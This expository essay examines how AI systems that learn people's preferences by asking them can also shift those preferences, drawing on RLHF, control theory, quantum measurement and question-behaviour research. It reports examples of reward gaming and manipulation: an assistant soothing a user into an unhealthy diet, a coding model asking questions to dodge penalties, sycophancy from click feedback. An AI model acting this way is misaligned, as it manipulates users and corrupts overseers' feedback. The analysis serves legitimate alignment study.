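# Why gathering information from an evaluator cannot always be separated from influencing the evaluator

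## Learning what people want by asking them

An AI system that acts on people's behalf has to find out what they want, and one common way is to ask them. Suppose a first-time hiker asks a shopping assistant for boots, giving a size, a price limit and a colour. The assistant asks whether the hiker wants a narrow or a wide fit. The hiker has never thought about it, answers "wide", and from then on passes over narrow boots that would have seemed fine a minute earlier. By asking, the assistant has gained information about the hiker's preferences and also changed them.

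*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses hiking boots to argue that a good assistant should ask questions that help newcomers form preferences, since they often have none about a feature until something in the conversation helps them form one. That seems right about boots, but a shop with too many wide boots in stock could have its assistant ask a hiker exactly the same question to clear them, and the hiker would form the same preference.

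The hiker is the *evaluator*, the person or system whose judgments the learner treats as the measure of success. The hiker's *standard of judgment* is whatever in the hiker determines how outcomes rank, in this case which boots are better than others. It differs from any one answer the hiker gives, much as the rules for scoring a dive differ from the score a judge gives.

### From feedback to a goal

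Many methods for learning goals come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a score to each outcome or course of events. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formalism before modifying it. In the standard version, the reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step from situation s to situation s′ by way of action a, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of scores. A developer can write down a reward function for a chess program, such as one point for a win, but nobody knows how to write one down for a helpful reply, so developers estimate it from people's feedback.

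The crudest evidence is a rating. For an update to ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal that came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. (The company's early assessment was that this change, in combination with others, may have helped to make the model sycophantic, that is, too ready to flatter and agree.)

Comparisons carry more detail and take little effort to make. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that it is often much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal reply from scratch. In one example, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources because such positions change. The person prefers the second reply, and that preference becomes one data point.

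Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns many such data points into a policy. Developers begin by fitting a reward model, a learned estimate r of the reward function, on the assumption that

P(a person prefers reply A to reply B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two replies have equal reward, the person picks either with probability one half. If one reply's reward is one point higher, the person picks it about 73 percent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 percent. The fitting procedure searches for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every reply would not change them. The developers then train the policy to produce replies that r scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because a policy that does so can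 exploit mistakes in r.

That formula has only one r, so it treats any inconsistency in a person's choices as noise around a fixed standard. Suppose an annotator comes to value cautious answers halfway through a session because the session itself has kept showing them next to blunt ones. The fit will then blend the earlier and later standards into a compromise that the annotator never held. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods generally assume that preferences are static, and that this assumption is false.

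A system can ask a person a clarifying question before it acts, or it can ask nothing and record what the person chooses. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion works rather like the question "do you want this?", because it presents an option the programmer might not have thought of. Asking and suggesting are both *informative actions*, a term for anything the learner does, whether a question, an example or a test, from whose result it learns something about the standard.

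### When learning and acting overlap

If developers collect all their comparisons and freeze the reward model before releasing a policy, they stop asking for preferences before the release. The annotators are often not the users either, so any effect the comparisons had on their tastes does not feed back into the product. Neither is true when a system keeps learning from the people who use it.

*Position* (2026) argues for continual learning after release, on the ground that developers who ignore the reward signal from a deployed system forgo improvement indefinitely. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with its coding model in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company serves a version of Composer to users, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases the next version, all in about five hours. Cursor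 calls such frequent retraining unusual, since most providers use static datasets or paid labellers. In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and the measure of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent.

Those figures could result from better code or, in principle, from a version that was better at getting programmers to accept its way of writing code. The second explanation is limited in programming because a program that crashes will keep crashing even if its author has come to like how it is written, but a system that recommends films or news has no such check.

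Composer's clarifying questions also became a problem during training, because how often it asked them depended partly on how asking affected its reward and not only on how much there was to find out. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed it to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if the team had not caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

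Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) describe a tidier loop in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. When a user requests their favourite drink, the agent checks its memory of that user, asks if it finds nothing, brings the drink, and revises the memory if the user objects. Liang and colleagues count a mistake whenever the agent's action differs from the best action under the preferences the user holds *at that moment*. Suppose those preferences switch at most K times over T rounds, a share γ of the rounds is ambiguous, and the agent asks k well-chosen questions with m possible answers in each ambiguous round. They prove that the expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than K + γT/m^k. If each question has two possible answers, asking five shrinks the second term by a factor of 32. By this measure, asking questions seems almost entirely beneficial.

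But K is an input to the analysis. Preferences drift on their own and the agent catches up; the argument doesn't cover drift caused by the agent's questions. Such drift wouldn't raise the count of mistakes either. If the assistant's question makes the hiker want wide boots, and the assistant stores "wide" in the same exchange, its memory matches the hiker's current preference and no mistake is counted.

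Carroll and colleagues extend this concern with a thought experiment about food. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she may ask for later. However, the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to soothe her, and she ends up truly content with a diet she had set out to give up. The example doesn't assume that present assistants treat anyone this way. It shows that when one system both collects a person's judgments and acts on that person, it can score well by changing how the person judges.

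### Answer, belief and standard

"The question changed the hiker" can mean several things, and it matters which.

A leading question may change an evaluator's answer without changing what the evaluator wants. If an assistant writes "You'll want a wide fit, yes?", a hiker in a hurry may type "yes" and go on choosing boots exactly as before. The assistant is then misinformed about the hiker's preferences.

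A question can also change what a person believes about the options. If asked, "Do you want a wide fit, given that this brand runs narrow?", the hiker learns that the brand runs narrow. The hiker now expects these boots to pinch and ranks them lower, but still wants the same thing as before, which is boots that don't pinch.

An evaluator's standard changes when a feature that didn't matter to them begins to matter. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) gives the example of a casual wine drinker who chooses by colour, sweetness and price. The drinker may well have some information about acidity and oak but not be influenced by it. Suppose a waiter asks how much oak the drinker likes, and oak starts to matter to them, even though they need not have learned anything new about any wine.

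Dietrich and List put this into a formula. Let S be the set of dimensions that currently motivate a person, and let v_j(x_j) be the value the person gives to option x on dimension j. The person then ranks options by

u_S(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over every dimension j in S.

Suppose boot A is worth 3 on price and 0 on width, and boot B is worth 2 on each. While only price is in S, A wins by 3 to 2. When width is added to S, B wins by 4 to 3, although no v_j and no belief about the boots has changed. Dietrich and List prove that, if at least three dimensions can matter, preferences take this additive form if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that people are indifferent between options that match on every dimension in S. The second is, roughly, that adding a dimension to S can change the ranking of two options only if they differ on that dimension.

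A traditional economist would object that a rational person's fundamental preferences are fixed and that every visible change comes from new information. On this view, the hiker always wanted comfort and has learned that width affects it. That is a plausible explanation for the boots, perhaps the better one, if the hiker really did not know that boots come in widths. It is much less convincing for the wine drinker, who already had the facts. Dietrich and List also point out that dimensions can drop out of S as well as enter it. Someone who grows rich may stop caring about how a policy affects the poor while remembering everything about poverty, and it is hard to describe that change as learning something.

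A learner usually observes only a click on the wide boots, which looks the same whether it came from haste, a new belief or a new standard. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a mere change of belief as a change in someone's reward function. But they add that existing methods capture beliefs, moods and biases along with preferences, and that nobody has a reliable way to separate them.

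*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with an AI assistant. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations without any questions. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged (60 percent compared with 46 percent), including more of the faulty ones (52 percent compared with 39 percent).

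A system that learned from acceptances would therefore have scored higher after asking questions, even with its faults. The questions probably didn't change anyone's standard, since the requirements stayed on the screen and nobody had a reason to stop wanting them. It seems more likely that people came to believe the assistant had understood them and could be left to do the task, because participants who answered questions rated it as better aligned with what they wanted, though their general trust in it was no higher. Some of the effect may not have come from a change in judgment, because the assistant tailored its recommendations to people's replies, which made them more suitable in some respects. We can't tell from the study's design how much of the extra acceptance this explains.

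Many questions, such as asking for a shoe size, surely leave the person's standard unchanged. But the questions most useful to a learner tend to be about things the person had not considered, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) lists drawing attention to something overlooked as a benefit that questions can have. In Dietrich and List's terms, drawing attention to a dimension that carried no weight is one of the ways a standard changes.

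If every useful question also changes the evaluator's standard, then finding out what the evaluator wants is not neutral. Any distinction between inquiry and manipulation must then rest on something other than whether the evaluator was influenced.

One candidate is the asker's intent, whether to learn about the person or to shift them. Another is the size of the change. The last is a baseline, a comparison with what the person would otherwise have wanted. The word *influence* already implies some comparison of that kind, because here it means a difference that the learner's action makes to the standard. As Carroll and colleagues insist, anyone who says that a system influenced a person has to answer the question "relative to what?"

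## What it would mean to separate finding out from influencing

If a learner could always get its information without changing the evaluator, developers could forbid all influence and would not need to distinguish inquiry from manipulation. Whether the learner can do this depends on the question and on what other actions are available. An informative action is *separable* if some available action gives the same information without changing the evaluator's standard of judgment.

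The relevant information is about the standard the evaluator had before the learner acted. In this section, a standard is "unchanged" if it is the same as it would have been at that moment had the learner done nothing. This baseline is provisional, but it is good enough for an exchange of a few seconds, in which a standard has little time to drift on its own. One action gives at least as much information as another if the learner could relabel its results, at random if need be, so that they have exactly the same probabilities as the other action's results for every standard the evaluator might have.

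Finding out the same thing may be separable from influencing in one case and not in another, depending on which ways of finding out are available. A shop with ten years of purchase records can often find out what a customer likes without asking, but a shop that opened this morning can't.

### Avoidable, practical and constitutive failures

Suppose an assistant has a hiker's last six orders on file, all for wide boots. It asks about width anyway and shows a picture of a fashionable narrow boot, and the hiker begins to want narrow ones. This failure is avoidable, because the assistant could have got the same information from the order file without changing what the hiker wanted. Finding out was separable from influencing in this case, and the assistant's mistake was choosing to ask.

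A failure is *practical* if the standard exists but every available way of learning about it also shifts it. The wine drinker who gives no weight to oak is a plausible case. A waiter who has never served this person can hardly find out how they feel about oak without naming it, and naming it may lead them to give it weight. The waiter could pour two unlabelled glasses that differ only in oak, but the drinker might then notice the difference and start to care about it. A practical failure can end, for example when someone finds the drinker's old receipts or thinks of a cleverer test.

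Receipts would not help with the hiker who had never thought about width, because there was nothing for them to record. That failure is *constitutive*, meaning that no standard on the matter exists until somebody asks. One might object that the hiker was always disposed to answer "wide", and that this disposition is a standard. This seems right if the hiker would have said "wide" however anyone asked, in which case the question revealed something already there. But if the answer would have varied with the wording, the hiker had a different disposition for each wording, and it is hard to see why one of them should count as what the hiker really wanted.

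The grades of failure need different remedies. Requiring a learner to use the least disturbing question available to it would prevent avoidable failures. It would only reduce practical ones, and it could not address constitutive ones, because no harmless question exists for comparison.

### Coast trips and mountain trips

One answer can mix information and influence. Suppose a travel service books one trip for each user. Half its users prefer the coast and half prefer the mountains, but the service doesn't know which users prefer which. Its coast trips are excellent and its mountain trips are poor. A coast-lover who goes to the coast scores the trip 10, a mountain-lover who goes to the mountains scores it 1, and anyone sent to the place they don't prefer scores it 0.

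If the service asks nothing, it does best to send everyone to the coast, for an expected score of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. (Sending everyone to the mountains would earn 0.5.)

If it could ask a harmless question, one that every user answers truthfully and that changes nobody, it could match every trip to the user, and the expected score would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. The information adds only 0.5 points, because the coast-lovers were going to the coast anyway and the mountain-lovers gain just one point each.

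The question the service actually asks mentions waking up to the sound of the sea, which makes one in five of the users who preferred the mountains switch to preferring the coast. Out of 100 users, 50 preferred the coast before the question and still do. Of the 50 who preferred the mountains, 10 now prefer the coast. Everyone answers truthfully, so 60 percent say "coast" and 40 percent say "mountains".

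How much does an answer reveal about what the user preferred before the question? Before asking, the service faces an even choice between two possibilities, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer of "mountains" removes all of it, because only people who preferred the mountains all along give that answer. An answer of "coast" leaves some doubt, since 50 of the 60 people who give it always preferred the coast and 10 did not. The uncertainty that remains is

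−(5/6) log₂(5/6) − (1/6) log₂(1/6) ≈ 0.65 bit.

This happens 60 percent of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.39 bit. The answer provides about 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bit of information about the earlier preference, but it is perfectly accurate about the user's current preference.

If the service books what people ask for, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, which is 1.4 more than it gets without asking. The harmless question would have brought 0.5 of this gain. The other 0.9 comes from influence, because one user in ten has moved from a trip worth 1 to a trip worth 10, and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If the score is based on users' earlier preferences instead, the converted users are in the wrong place and score 0, so the total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4.

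| What the service does | Score by preferences at the time of the trip | Score by earlier preferences | Information about earlier preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 bits |
| Asks the harmless question | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 bit |
| Mentions the sea and ignores the answer | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 bits |
| Mentions the sea and uses the answer | 6.4 | 5.4 | 0.61 bit |

The third row shows that the split into 0.5 and 0.9 depends on which contribution is counted first. Suppose the service talks about the sea, converts the same users, and then sends everyone to the coast without listening to anybody. It scores 6.0. Counted in that order, influence adds 1.0 and information adds only 0.4. The total is the same, but part of it comes from the two working together, and the order determines how much of that part is credited to each. Starting from the harmless question is the natural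 order here, because separability is about what the learner could have had without any influence.

The problem gets worse as the question becomes more persuasive. If the question converts a share c of the mountain-lovers, the score by preferences at the time of the trip is 5.5 + 4.5c, and the score by earlier preferences is 5.5 − 0.5c. At c = 1 everyone says "coast", so the answers carry no information about what anyone used to want, yet the service scores a perfect 10 by preferences at the time of the trip. A service that picked its questions by the scores that followed would therefore choose the least informative question it could find.

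The question about the sea is separable if the harmless question is available. The service could ask the harmless question, randomly relabel one in five "mountains" answers as "coast", and have exactly the 0.61 bit that the persuasive question gave it. This shows that the persuasive question offered no information that the harmless one lacked.

The service can't detect any of this from its own records. A log with 60 percent "coast" answers and an average score of 6.4 looks the same as the log of a service whose users were 60 percent coast-lovers from the start. To tell the two apart, the service could give a random half of its users the harmless wording, much as researchers shuffle the order of survey questions. It would then see 50 percent "coast" answers in that group and 60 percent in the other, but it still wouldn't know which users had changed. If both wordings influenced people, the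 comparison would give only the difference between the two effects.

### Steering and probing

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems such as rockets or chemical plants using measurements. Engineers in this field have studied actions that both inform and change things since at least 1960, when Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* introduced the idea of dual control. According to Corva's *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Feldbaum saw that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards the goal and probe it, which means disturbing it to learn how it responds.

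Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show the conflict between the two jobs in about the simplest system there is. Let x be how far a room is from its target temperature, and let u be the setting of a heating and cooling unit whose strength b nobody has measured. Then

next x = a·x + b·u + noise,

and the controller wants to keep x² + U·u² low, where x² is the cost of discomfort and U·u² is the cost of running the unit. Someone who knew b would set u = −abx / (U + b²). The controller has only an estimate of b, with mean μ and variance σ². It could act as if the estimate were true and set

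u = −aμx / (U + μ²).

Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*. Or it could allow for its own uncertainty, which gives the more cautious

u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²).

Once the controller sees the resulting temperature, the variance of its estimate of b falls to σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q), where Q is the variance of the noise. If a, μ, U and Q are all 1, the room is 10 degrees too warm, and σ² is 98, certainty equivalence sets the unit to −5 and cuts the variance from 98 to about 0.04. But with b this uncertain, that setting could easily leave the room 45 degrees too cold. The cautious rule sets the unit to −0.1, which is safe but leaves the variance at about 49. As its uncertainty grows, the cautious controller acts less and therefore learns less. In the limit it neither acts nor learns, however hot the room gets. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

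In this system the setting u changes the temperature and also determines how much the controller will know about b, which is called the *dual effect*. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, used simulations of a two-step problem to measure how much this effect can be worth. In one version, the best initial guess about the strength of the control was zero. A certainty-equivalence controller did nothing at the first step, since on that guess no action would help, and so it learned nothing it could use at the second. Its average cost over 10,000 runs was 24.10. The best first action, a push of 1.67, reduced the average cost to 17.60. In the other six versions, though, the risk of a large push outweighed the value of what the controller would have learned from it.

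### When a controller can ignore what its actions reveal

Finding the best mixture of steering and probing is computationally intractable, as Wittenmark (2002) notes in *Adaptive dual control*, so engineers would like to know when they can leave probing out. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) gave the classic answer in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* for linear-quadratic problems, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and the control, and the cost is a sum of squares. They proved that certainty equivalence is optimal for every such cost if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order, meaning that past control actions do not affect the variance of the controller's error in estimating the state.

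A controller can push a system around without affecting how well it knows the system, provided it knows how far each push moves the system and its sensor works equally well everywhere. If it moves something by 5, it can subtract the 5, which leaves it as uncertain as it was before the push. Its actions do affect what it learns when the sensor works better in some places than in others, as when someone walks closer to a sign to read it. Corva gives an example in which an agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2. If the sensor's noise is the same in both places, either choice brings the same information. If the variance of the noise is instead 1 + x², staying brings about 0.55 nats (a unit like the bit, but larger) and moving about 0.17.

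Subtraction would work for some questions too. Suppose the travel service's question raised every user's liking for the coast by exactly one point. If the service knew this, it could subtract the point and recover everyone's earlier preferences. But the question about the sea converts one mountain-lover in five, and the service can't tell which. It can correct the overall share who prefer the coast from 60 percent back to 50, but it can't correct the individual answers. So a learner may know exactly what people used to want even though its question changed their preferences.

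*Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) confirms half of Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem, that certainty equivalence is optimal when there is no dual effect, but shows that the converse is false. In its counterexample, the state is initially equally likely to be positive or negative. At the first step the sensor always returns zero, so the best estimate of the state is zero and certainty equivalence prescribes no action. At the second step the sensor shows only the state's sign.

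A report of that kind is most useful when both answers are equally likely. With no push at the first step, it cuts the variance to about 36 percent of its earlier value. With a strong push to one side, the sensor nearly always gives the same answer, so its report carries almost no information. The control therefore has a dual effect. But the controller gets the most information by not pushing, which is also the certainty-equivalent action. The original proof missed this case because it relied on the certainty-equivalent action changing with the penalty on control effort. When the estimate is zero, the action is zero whatever the penalty.

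Derpich and Yüksel also propose a weaker condition that is still enough. The controller's errors need to be unaffected only within some set of policies that includes the best one and the certainty-equivalent one. Their example is a sensor that is exact while the state stays within certain limits and noisy outside them. A sensible controller always keeps the state within those limits, so its actions never affect the sensor's accuracy, although a large enough push would. Whether finding out can be separated from influencing likewise depends on which actions are being considered.

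Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, take this further with an even simpler system, y = θu + noise. The controller's belief about θ has mean m and variance P, and after it chooses u the variance is P / (1 + Pu²). Every nonzero input therefore reduces the variance, so the dual effect is always present. They ask whether the information gained reduces later costs. Let J(m, P) be the future cost the controller expects given its belief. They prove, for reasonably smooth J, that the choice of input does not affect the expected future cost exactly when J satisfies the heat equation, ∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m². Certainty equivalence is then the best choice at that step, provided that it also minimizes the immediate cost.

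Their example J = m² + λP shows why. If an observation lowers the variance P by η, the term λP falls by λη. But the observation also moves the mean m by an unpredictable amount, which raises the expected value of m² by η. The net change in expected J is (1 − λ)η. When λ is 1, the controller is indifferent to information. When λ is greater than 1, it will depart from certainty equivalence to get more information, and when λ is less than 1, it will do so to avoid information. The result covers one step at a time, and Wang and colleagues leave open when certainty equivalence is best over a whole sequence of decisions.

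The travel service does best by taking every answer at face value, even if its trips are scored only by people's earlier preferences. When someone answers "coast", a coast trip has an expected score of 5/6 × 10 ≈ 8.3 by those preferences, compared with about 0.17 for a mountain trip. So if a system does well by believing what people say, that is no evidence that its questions didn't influence them.

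### A cost function that moves

In all these problems the cost function stays fixed. The controller may be unsure about the room, the heater or the sensor, and its actions may affect what it knows about them, but a room that is two degrees too warm has a cost of 4 both before and after the action. The question about the sea changes the scoring. For a converted user, the score for a coast trip rises from 0 to 10 and the score for a mountain trip falls from 1 to 0.

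An engineer might reply that the standard can be made part of the state. Klenske and Hennig do something similar when they combine the physical state and the unknown parameters into one larger state, which they then control. If each user's taste is treated as another state variable, and the cost is a fixed function of the trip and the taste, the travel problem becomes an ordinary dual control problem.

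This is mathematically sound, but the controller will then treat a person's taste the way it treats the temperature of a room, and push it towards values that improve its score. Carroll and colleagues' food assistant does this to Alice. The service solves the problem as posed by asking about the sea, which scores 6.4. The model doesn't distinguish the 0.9 that came from influence from the 0.5 that came from information. To distinguish them, somebody has to decide that the earlier preferences are the ones that count. The question about the sea then scores only 5.4, so the service asks the harmless question, which scores 5.5. Control theory can work out the best policy under either decision, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them. The problem doesn't arise for Klenske and Hennig, because their unknown parameters describe how the system responds and are assumed, for simplicity, to stay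 constant, so probing can reveal them but can't alter them.

The standard model in Derpich and Yüksel's paper also makes a less visible assumption, that taking a reading does not itself disturb the system. The sensor reading depends on the state, but the next state depends only on the current state, the control and some noise. Asking a person a question may itself disturb the person, and physics has a theorem about measurements that disturb what they measure.

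### No information without disturbance

*No Information Without Disturbance* (Busch, 2007) makes precise the old claim that quantum measurements disturb what they measure. Disturbing a system here means only changing its state. If a measurement leaves every possible state of a system unchanged, then each result has the same probability whatever the state was, so the results carry no information about the state.

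The proof starts with a device that either clicks or doesn't, and that leaves every state unchanged when we average over both outcomes. Physicists call a state pure if it is not a mixture of other states. When a pure state goes in, the part with a click and the part without one must add up to that state, so each part must be a scaled-down copy of it. The scale of the first part is the probability of a click. Busch then uses the linearity of quantum operations to show that this probability is the same for every state.

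Polarized light illustrates the role of linearity. No measurement can distinguish a beam in which half the photons are polarized horizontally and half vertically from one in which half are polarized at 45 degrees and half at 135. The photons that come with a click must therefore also be indistinguishable between the two beams. Suppose the device clicked more often for horizontal photons than for vertical ones. The clicked photons from the first beam would then be mostly horizontal. But any mixture of the two diagonal polarizations, when measured as horizontal or vertical, gives each result half the time, so the clicked photons from the second beam would not show this excess. The click rates must therefore be equal, which means the device can't distinguish horizontal from vertical.

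This argument does not apply to a coin lying on a table, because there is only one way to mix heads and tails half and half. When someone looks at the coin, the two possible events, "it was heads and stays heads" and "it was tails and stays tails", together amount to leaving it alone. *Information and disturbance in operational probabilistic theories* (D'Ariano, Perinotti and Tosini, 2019) proves, for a very broad class of possible physical theories, that a theory allows no information without disturbance exactly when doing nothing cannot be split into informative alternatives, as it can with the coin. Quantum mechanics meets this condition, and so do many other theories. At the other extreme, all information is available without disturbance only if every system in the theory is classical, as coins are.

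Even in quantum mechanics, the theorem is about all possible states taken together. If a physicist already knows that a photon is polarized either horizontally or vertically, an ideal measurement can determine which without changing the polarization. Disturbance becomes unavoidable when the photon might also be polarized diagonally.

The theorem is a good analogy for a question that changes whoever answers it, but it proves nothing about minds. Its proof depends on two different mixtures being physically the same, and nobody has shown that standards of judgment have that property. They clearly lack it in the travel example, where a population of half coast-lovers and half mountain-lovers is not also some other mixture, and a harmless question could exist without contradiction. Such a model of an evaluator allows both harmless and harmful questions, and mathematics alone can't determine which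 kind a given question is. To find out whether talk of the sea changes anyone's mind, somebody has to try it on some travellers, leave others alone, and compare what the two groups do afterwards.

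## What experiments show about asking people questions

Testing whether a question changes the people who hear it requires two things that most surveys lack. The first is a group that nobody questions. Asking the same people before and after can't replace this group, because the "before" measurement is itself a question. The second is an outcome measured without asking another question. Suppose researchers ask half the residents of a town whether they intend to exercise, and two months later ask everybody how much they exercised. The people who answered twice may report more exercise because they did more, or because they remember their first answer and want the second to match it. A gym's entry records avoid this problem because nobody has to answer a question to produce them.

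Psychologists have a standard way to meet the first requirement, the *Solomon four-group design*, which Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. Suppose the researchers also want to test a leaflet about exercise. They assign people at random to four groups, here with made-up results:

| Group | Questions beforehand | Leaflet | Weekly exercise afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 4.0 hours |
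| 2 | Yes | No | 2.5 hours |
| 3 | No | Yes | 2.8 hours |
| 4 | No | No | 2.0 hours |

The effect of asking is 0.5 hours (group 2 minus group 4). The leaflet adds 0.8 hours for people who answered no questions (group 3 minus group 4) and 1.5 hours for people who did (group 1 minus group 2), so the questions also made people more responsive to the leaflet. A trial with only the first two groups would put the leaflet's effect at 1.5 hours, nearly twice its effect on ordinary readers, who aren't questioned first. All four groups go through the final measurement, so comparing them can't show whether that measurement changes anyone, and it is still better to take it from records than from a closing questionnaire.

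### The question-behaviour effect

People sometimes change what they do after answering questions about it, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. In a study by Williams, Block and Fitzsimons, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent. The students reported their own exercise, so part of the rise could be a change in what they reported rather than in how much they exercised.

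People who return a questionnaire about giving blood are probably keener donors than people who throw it away, so comparing only those who return it with people who were never sent one would show an effect even if the questionnaire did nothing. Godin and colleagues therefore followed everyone they had sent a questionnaire, whether or not it came back, and observed effects up to 12 months later.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests with 54,985 participants. They expressed each result as

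d = (average for people who answered the questions − average for people who did not) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The combined estimate was d = 0.24. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who answered questions does more of it than about 59 percent of the people who did not, where no effect would give 50 percent. For a yes-or-no behaviour, a common conversion multiplies the odds by e^(1.81d). Something that 14 percent of people would do anyway then becomes something that about 20 percent do. By the same conversion the exercise study found a d of about 0.42, so the best-known illustration is a good deal stronger than the typical result.

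The effect varied widely. It was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them, but 91 percent of the laboratory studies measured behaviour immediately after the question, compared with 4 percent of the others, so the laboratory figure mostly reflects behaviour within minutes of being asked. Asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended had an effect of 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. However, all the studies of intention took place in the field, and most measured the outcome long after the question. The effect was no larger when people reported their own behaviour (0.19) than when researchers used records or direct observation (0.25), so it is unlikely to come entirely from people describing themselves more flatteringly.

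### Why a question might change behaviour

Three explanations have had the most attention. The first, *attitude accessibility*, is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind and so makes the person more likely to act on it. People who like flossing would floss more after being asked about it, while those who dislike it might floss less. Some experiments find that questions reduce a behaviour among people with negative attitudes to it. Wood and colleagues tested the idea across studies with an index that multiplied how favourable a typical participant's attitude would be by the share of people who answered. The index only just predicted larger effects, explaining less than 0.1 percent of the variation between studies, and it predicted nothing once the analysis accounted for other differences between them. It is also hard to see how an attitude that comes briefly to mind could still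 affect blood donation a year later.

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of noticing that one's behavior doesn't match one's beliefs about how to behave. A question about exercise reminds people that they ought to exercise and haven't, and exercising relieves the discomfort. But raters' judgments of how uncomfortable each study's participants would have felt about such a mismatch did not predict the size of the effect. Questions about shopping also had larger effects than questions about helping others, although few people feel guilty about not buying groceries online.

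The remaining explanation is *mental simulation*. To say whether they will do something, people imagine doing it, and the ease of imagining it makes it seem more likely and easier to start. If so, asking should have a larger effect on behaviour that is easier to picture, but Wood and colleagues found that the effect was smaller.

These tests are fairly imprecise because outside raters had to guess what participants felt or imagined, so they can miss a real cause. *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, by Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, reviewed 104 studies, some unpublished, and found varying degrees of support for four groups of explanations.

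In *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2019) tried to produce dissonance directly. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group answered 102 questions about health habits, another answered the same questions after reading a message urging them to live healthily, and the third answered similar questions about shopping. Four weeks later, 1,534 people reported on their habits. The group that read the message reported the healthiest habits. The group that only answered health questions reported more healthy behaviour than the shopping group, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

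This is weak evidence for dissonance. According to the message, healthier living could prevent up to a third of cancers, which is a reason to eat vegetables whether or not one feels uncomfortable. The study's check on the message also casts some doubt on the main result. Among people who had read the message, those who admitted giving the answers they thought they should give reported stronger intentions to be healthy. If the message led people to misreport their intentions, it could also have led them to misreport how many vegetables they ate.

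### How much survives stricter tests

Small studies give imprecise results, so they should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. In Wood and colleagues' collection, the imprecise studies clustered on the side of large effects, as would happen if researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. A standard correction adds imaginary studies until the scatter is symmetrical. Here it added 18 and reduced the estimate to 0.15.

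Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in *Commentary: The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, argued that this bias should be taken seriously because researchers often test the effect within a larger trial about something else and need not report the test if it finds nothing. Rodrigues and colleagues also objected that Wood and colleagues had included studies without random assignment and had not formally assessed the risk of bias. Their own earlier review of 33 randomized comparisons on health behaviour found an effect of 0.09. Wilding, Conner, Sandberg and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, found an effect of 0.14 across 94 tests, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies.

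| Estimate | Effect size | A behaviour that 14 percent would do anyway rises to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wood and colleagues, all 116 tests | 0.24 | 20 percent |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 18 percent |
| Wilding and colleagues (2016), 94 tests | 0.14 | 17 percent |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, randomized health studies only | 0.09 | 16 percent |

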